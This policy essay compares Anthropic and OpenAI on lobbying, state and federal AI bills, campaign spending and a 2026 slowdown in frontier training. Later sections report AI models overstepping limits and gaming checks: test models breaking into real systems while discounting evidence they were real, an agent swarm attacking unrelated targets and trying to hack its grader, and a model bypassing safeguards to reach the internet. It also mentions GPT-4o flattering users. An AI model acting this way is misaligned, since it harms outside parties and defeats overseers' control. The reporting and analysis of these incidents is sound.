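How the companies earn money probably shapes a good deal of their everyday conduct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reward answers that people like. A firm that sells coding tools gets different feedback, because programmers can tell whether the code runs even if the model flatters them. Concern for business customers also explains why Anthropic restored the option to have no data retained.

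Differences between the companies' customers don't explain the costlier decisions well. Anthropic withheld Mythos from businesses for months, though they would have paid well for it. The military dispute is a better comparison, because both companies faced the same demand from the same customer and only Anthropic refused. Different beliefs about who should set the limits on military use explain this more naturally than different sales.

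The two influences are hard to separate because the companies did not acquire their customers by chance. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and by the time it released a chatbot to the public, most people who wanted one were already using ChatGPT, so businesses were the market still open to it. Some of Anthropic's conduct that now seems to result from who its customers are may therefore go back to an early decision to be careful. That decision also spared the company the cost of serving hundreds of millions of free users.

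## What the companies ask of lawmakers

A company that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken can ask for a law that binds its rivals too. Leaders of both companies have called for AI regulation, but their requests have changed. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic's requests became stricter. In 2024 it argued against enforcing safety rules before a model had done any harm, but by June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release.

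### The state bills

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave the amended bill lukewarm support | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead | Became law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticised the version that lawmakers passed, welcomed the one the governor signed | Welcomed the signed version | Became law, December 2025 |

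SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. In July 2024 Anthropic asked State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to drop most of the enforcement that could take place before harm occurred. The online post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes its request to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Anthropic argued that the industry was still working out which precautions were best. But this approach relies on lawsuits, which Trout considers a weak deterrent to catastrophes.

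Lawmakers made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Wiener replied that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to any company doing business in the state. Newsom vetoed the bill.

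Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mainly about transparency. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, in part by removing a requirement for independent audits. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version and was not the reason the bill was limited, though he doesn't specify which provisions it argued for.

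OpenAI neither endorsed nor openly opposed SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so it would have had little new to do. The final law lets California accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of its own, which gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. Also that August, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode was backing the bill, for his private messages about it. OpenAI said it was looking into Encode's possible links with Musk, who was suing the company. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. A year later he also became one of Anthropic's sharpest critics.

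After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that key definitions were too broad, that a company might have no chance to correct a fault before the state penalised it, and that large fines for minor breaches could threaten small firms. The bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, disputed these criticisms, and some people in the AI safety community accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, with a top fine of $3 million instead of $30 million. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass but did not mention the earlier criticism.

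The two companies differed more clearly in 2026. In April OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic, which had argued in 2024 for relying on liability, opposed it. Illinois also adopted a transparency law, SB 315, with Anthropic's support. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill to require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and to let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

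OpenAI's endorsement could be a small case of upward convergence, since two years earlier the company had told California to leave the subject to Congress. OpenAI may also have been trying to replace a strict bill with a mild one. Without the stricter bill, it would have had little reason to support even the mild one, so the endorsement doesn't show that it had come to want state regulation.

### Rival bills in Congress

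Congress can undo all of these bills with a single act that overrides state laws (preemption). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congress then considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay that June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he asked for federal transparency rules instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

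A year later the question was what Congress should offer in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill, but *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) judged that a deal was a long way off. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

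Anthropic published its own proposal in June, together with Amodei's essay. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If private organisations did the testing, the government would authorise and inspect them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal.

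OpenAI also wanted a national framework, one that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders. Axios said the two companies' proposals for federal law were similar, and that the companies differed more at the state level.

### The leaked draft

On 16 October, a month after Amodei called for a slowdown, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) set out its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent danger.

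To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The requirement that the risk be imminent would be hard to meet. A model that can help design a weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone tries to use it for that, and Commerce could seldom prove when someone would try.

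Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but not child safety or civil rights laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the FRONTIER Act's preemption mostly similar to the draft's, but the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

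Safety advocates had three other main objections, all of which Hashim reports:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
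- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. With state laws gone, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules, in a field that changes every few months.

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape control, and automated AI research. But it fell short of what Anthropic had asked for in June, when Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. This comparison is more damaging than the one with the FRONTIER Act, because Anthropic wrote both the draft and the June proposal.

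Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet ready for legislation. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law, though it was probably time to revisit them. He promised to rewrite the section on preemption so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the need for "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse of the blocking power, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used it. He said Anthropic had to consider the full range of concerns about preemption because some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that didn't also limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

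That may describe Congress fairly, but it doesn't explain the draft well. As Mowshowitz observed, a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it is asking for, and later compromises start from there. A company that expects to make concessions would normally ask for more than it hopes to get.

Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary power. The Pentagon had tried to cut it off from its suppliers in February, and an export order had forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks in the summer. Mowshowitz wanted to guard against abuse differently, by letting the government stop a model immediately and having a court hear a quick challenge afterwards. That would protect the public while judges decided, though some sales would be lost if the government was wrong. Anthropic's draft instead put the delay before the government could stop a model.

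The draft might not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of the summer. Stanciuc reports that it barred other agencies from suspending a model, while Cimino said it left export controls and other national security powers in place. If Cimino was right, the draft would have made it hard to suspend a model formally, but the government could still have used an improvised export order against one.

### Campaign money

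Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main committee supporting President Trump. Brockman told Wired that he made the gift to support OpenAI's mission. He was also a founding donor of Leading the Future, a campaign committee set up in August 2025 to oppose politicians who wanted strict AI rules. The committee started with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of RAISE.

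In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by former members of Congress from both parties that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This gift is not strictly comparable to those from Brockman and his wife, who spent their own money. Their gifts don't prove what OpenAI wanted as a company, although Brockman is its president and stood to gain from looser rules. Anthropic's gift was a corporate decision. It was small relative to the company's revenue, but Anthropic made it while negotiating with a Pentagon run by people whose allies favoured looser rules.

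Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By then, committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had done badly, that the safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature.

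The campaign money probably had little effect on these results. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Candidates backed by safety groups may have won mainly because it was a good year for Democrats. More than 30 local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, which is clearer evidence of how the public feels about the industry.

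### Open models, copying and chips

OpenAI and Anthropic agree most about Chinese competitors that train cheap models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI complained about it to a congressional committee. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, critics said that distillation is an ordinary part of AI development and that Anthropic was in a poor position to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

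Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 Axios described the two companies as united in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer update the safeguards or cut off someone who misuses the model. Supporters of open models see the lack of central control as an advantage, and researchers value being able to inspect and modify them.

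The companies stayed publicly united for about a week before OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, called less capable open models "a public good", and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do little against hostile governments. He still wanted tighter controls on what makes powerful models dangerous. Signing was consistent with OpenAI's release of its own open-weight models in 2025, but OpenAI also kept complaining about distillation. Axios thought OpenAI and Anthropic were often closer in substance than in tone.

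Anthropic and OpenAI disagree more about chip exports. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and in January 2026 he compared selling them there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, which makes those chips, had agreed to invest in Anthropic two months earlier. Altman told reporters in 2025 that he doubted export controls would work, and Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI was ending its support for them.

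### Do the rules suit the largest firms?

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was using safety as an excuse for rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. SB 53 is a poor example of such rules, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

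The charge is more plausible for open-weight models. A rule requiring every powerful model to have safeguards its developer could update would favour companies that keep their models closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. The danger Amodei describes is real, but so is the commercial advantage, and a company might ask for the rule because it sincerely believed in the danger or only because it wanted the advantage.

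SB 53 added little to Anthropic's compliance burden, but supporting it brought the company into conflict with the Trump administration, which was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill is better evidence of sincerity, because regular independent tests and the threat of a lawsuit would have restricted Anthropic as much as any competitor. OpenAI preferred the version without these provisions, which also suggests that a large lab would not support such rules merely because it is large.

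The October draft could have suited large companies in a different way. It would have burdened start-ups very little but replaced state laws with weak federal ones that officials could not strengthen. OpenAI's requests to override state laws could have had a similar effect. Sacks overlooks this possibility when he complains about excessive regulation. Anthropic's earlier support for costly rules does not exclude it either, since the company wrote the draft after an export order had taken its own best models off the market.

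## The slowdown of autumn 2026 and who copied whom

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. By the end of November each company had postponed some of its training, and on 30 November, within hours of each other, they published proposals for rules that would bind every frontier lab. One company may have copied the other, or both may have reacted to the same events or prepared for the same laws. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

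### Before Amodei's essay

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts the number of employees at 1,134, including staff at OpenAI. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, but Amodei later adopted its title as the name of his own goal.

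Two days after the letter, Anthropic began disclosing incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it had disclosed four by 9 September. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, lists OpenAI among the companies with similar escapes that summer.

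Amodei considered the incident at OpenAI the most serious. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

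OpenAI had started changing its rules and taking extra precautions almost four weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing power it needed by about 20%.

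On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction. That same week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). On 11 September Fortune asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and agree on a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, but he declined to describe private discussions in advance.

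Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning, a Saturday. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

### What the September promises required

Amodei proposed three steps: frontier labs would admit outside evaluators; democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and the United States would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He also said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

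Only the first step bound Anthropic. It promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, with no end date, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. They would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same and share more soon.

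The two men differed a little on the second step. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could hold safety talks without fear of a lawsuit. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models sometime in September. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it did so after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders would need the exact dates of the pause to judge how much it hurt OpenAI competitively, or to tell whether it came before or after Amodei's essay.

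On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. It offered some first guidelines but named no outside body to enforce its proposal.

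The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic and the other signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge spread the idea behind Anthropic's first step beyond the two rivals, but the accord set no limit on speed.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic began keeping its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team had six people and that Anthropic could require them to remove some sensitive findings.

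Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major product of the arrangement, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim during a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR disclosed the redactions and described which important evidence they covered.

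Before METR's team arrived, the essayist Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not be a real check. Gyges pointed out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges also thought METR had too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

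The redactions support the point about authority, but they don't show that METR's conclusions were wrong. A small team with access can still find things that outsiders without it would miss. So Anthropic has kept its promise to admit evaluators, although they have less power than Amodei's comparison suggests.

### The proposals and delays of November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI would contain models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely when staff used them, and guard against large-scale misuse after release. The paper also has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them. The summer's incidents happened in the first two stages, when nobody outside the companies was using the models.

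The following week Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable their models could become. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and published OpenAI's scores. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

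Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. But labs would have to agree on the test text and keep it out of training. A limit on perplexity alone might also let companies keep improving models through reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model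 internal didn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Six days later both companies made their announcements, beginning with Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, which says Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei added that the delay wasn't due to an incident or "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". This is consistent with the worries that Axios reported, because staff can fear what a model might do without thinking it has done anything yet.

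Some news reports confused the pretraining delay with two other delays at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic itself decides whether to extend the pretraining delay, and Amodei said it might do so if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

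Under the fourth measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and gives no end date. It can keep using older models for that research in the meantime, and it decides which new models count as advancing the frontier. METR's team could check whether Anthropic observes the wait, since the evaluators' role includes verifying the company's commitments.

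Altman and Brockman published their statement later that day. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that labs should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and called this a commitment every frontier lab should make.

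They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since a shared measure is a necessary start, but the statement commits OpenAI to nothing specific until other labs agree. The second principle also resembles the promise Anthropic made alone in 2023 and withdrew nine months before OpenAI proposed it for everyone.

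### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of the measures. The table's first milestone is AI that can fully automate AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

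| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the next model will start later but with better methods. Six weeks could therefore cost Anthropic a lot commercially and still do little to postpone the danger. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

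The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h near a cliff in thick fog, and now thought slowing to 85 km/h was more accurate. He assumed there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

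Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Part of it may add no delay, since the company has to test a new model before relying on it anyway. Lifland still thought the experiment was useful as practice.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more about what should come next. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach a threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for improving their safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He thinks that with the current science, disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable, and a cap would not depend on settling them. He also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

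One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would now spend the same computing power on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out about such a deception. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Zarkesh also described such a move. This makes the suspicion less likely to be right, because reassigning that many specialists takes them off model development and is much harder to fake than a date.

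### Three explanations for the likeness

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Saying it might slow down | 12 September, in public | Week of 7 September, to staff |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Committed on 12 September, METR at work by 15 October | Promised two and a half hours after Amodei's essay |
| Putting off training | From November, announced on 30 November | In September |
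| Safety assessment before training goes ahead | Proposed as a legal duty on 30 November | Proposed on 28 September |
| Safeguards before each new threshold, for all labs | 30 November | Later on 30 November |
| Wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days, announced on 30 November | Not among its two principles |

The promise about evaluators is the best evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Altman named the practice, praised it and said his company would follow, whereas the evidence of copying in the 2023 safety frameworks was little more than their timing. But Altman had mentioned private discussions the day before, so he may have known what Amodei would propose, or helped shape it. There is also less public evidence that OpenAI has carried out its promise than that Anthropic has.

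OpenAI stopped a training run about two months before Anthropic delayed one, and Anthropic has acknowledged that OpenAI was the first to assess the risks of internal training. OpenAI's pause was partly an emergency response to an escape, whereas Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as a precaution. Even so, Anthropic, the careful company here, adopted a practice that OpenAI had already begun. This is consistent with Amodei's theory, since he has said that Anthropic follows others when they do something great.

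He believes that rivals adopt good practices mainly because recruits ask about them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that this evidence is flawed, because candidates may cite a practice in order to fit in at Anthropic and so lead the companies they turn down to overestimate its importance. In any case, recruitment works too slowly to explain a reply within hours.

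Shared events explain the timing better. OpenAI changed its monitoring after one incident and paused training after another, and Amodei cited the first incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which both companies could see in their own laboratories. Employees of both companies had signed the same letter in July, before Anthropic disclosed its first incident, and by November they had the same fears about unreleased models. This resembles what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, which can explain why both companies wanted to slow down, but not why both chose evaluators with badges and laptops.

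Both companies also expected regulation. Amodei published his first essay 52 days before the midterm elections, when some members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. By 30 November the Democrats had won both houses, and both companies were in effect telling the new Congress what laws to write.

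Fear of regulation doesn't fully explain this, though, because Amodei didn't ask for a mild law. In his second essay, he says that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's leaked draft bill from six weeks earlier would have overridden several state safety laws, and the backlash against it probably contributed to the change. A wish to influence the law explains the public proposals well, but not why OpenAI stopped training in September.

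Share listings are a weaker explanation. In September Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic did go public, and its shares were already trading when Amodei announced the delays. If Anthropic had meant the delays to help sell its shares, it would have announced them before the sale. Anthropic may have written its September essay partly to reassure investors, but OpenAI was taking similar steps while postponing its own listing.

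### A slowdown on the leaders' terms

Karpf objected to letting Amodei set the industry's pace, pointing to Anthropic's commercial success. His objection applies most strongly to the measures Amodei wants for every company. If all companies slow down together, the leader keeps its lead, but a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's own delays are therefore better evidence of good faith than its proposals for a law.

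David Sacks suspected both companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller rivals. On the night of 12 September he dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Both delayed some training, so by his own test they deserve some benefit of the doubt. He still called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

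The charge has some basis. The proposed rules apply to frontier models, so they would most burden a company that had nearly caught up with the leaders but could not yet afford similar safeguards. A safety advocate would say that such a company most needs the rules, while Sacks would see it as a competitor being kept out.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers are a useful comparison because several had similar incidents and all faced the same politicians. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction but said the details needed work. Koray Kavukcuoglu was by then running Google DeepMind day to day. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

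Meta's chief executive was not among the four leaders who called for a slower pace on 12 September. On 12 October the company introduced its most capable models so far in its announcement *Muse Wonder*. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, had agreed with Amodei within an hour. But on 10 November he predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

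Releasing a strong model doesn't break a promise to slow down, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 that November. But Google, Meta and Musk's company aren't known to have done anything that autumn to match OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's delays. So incidents and political pressure alone were probably not enough to make a company delay training. Anthropic and OpenAI may have gone further because they had the strongest models, and therefore the most alarming test results, or because so many of their own researchers were asking them to.
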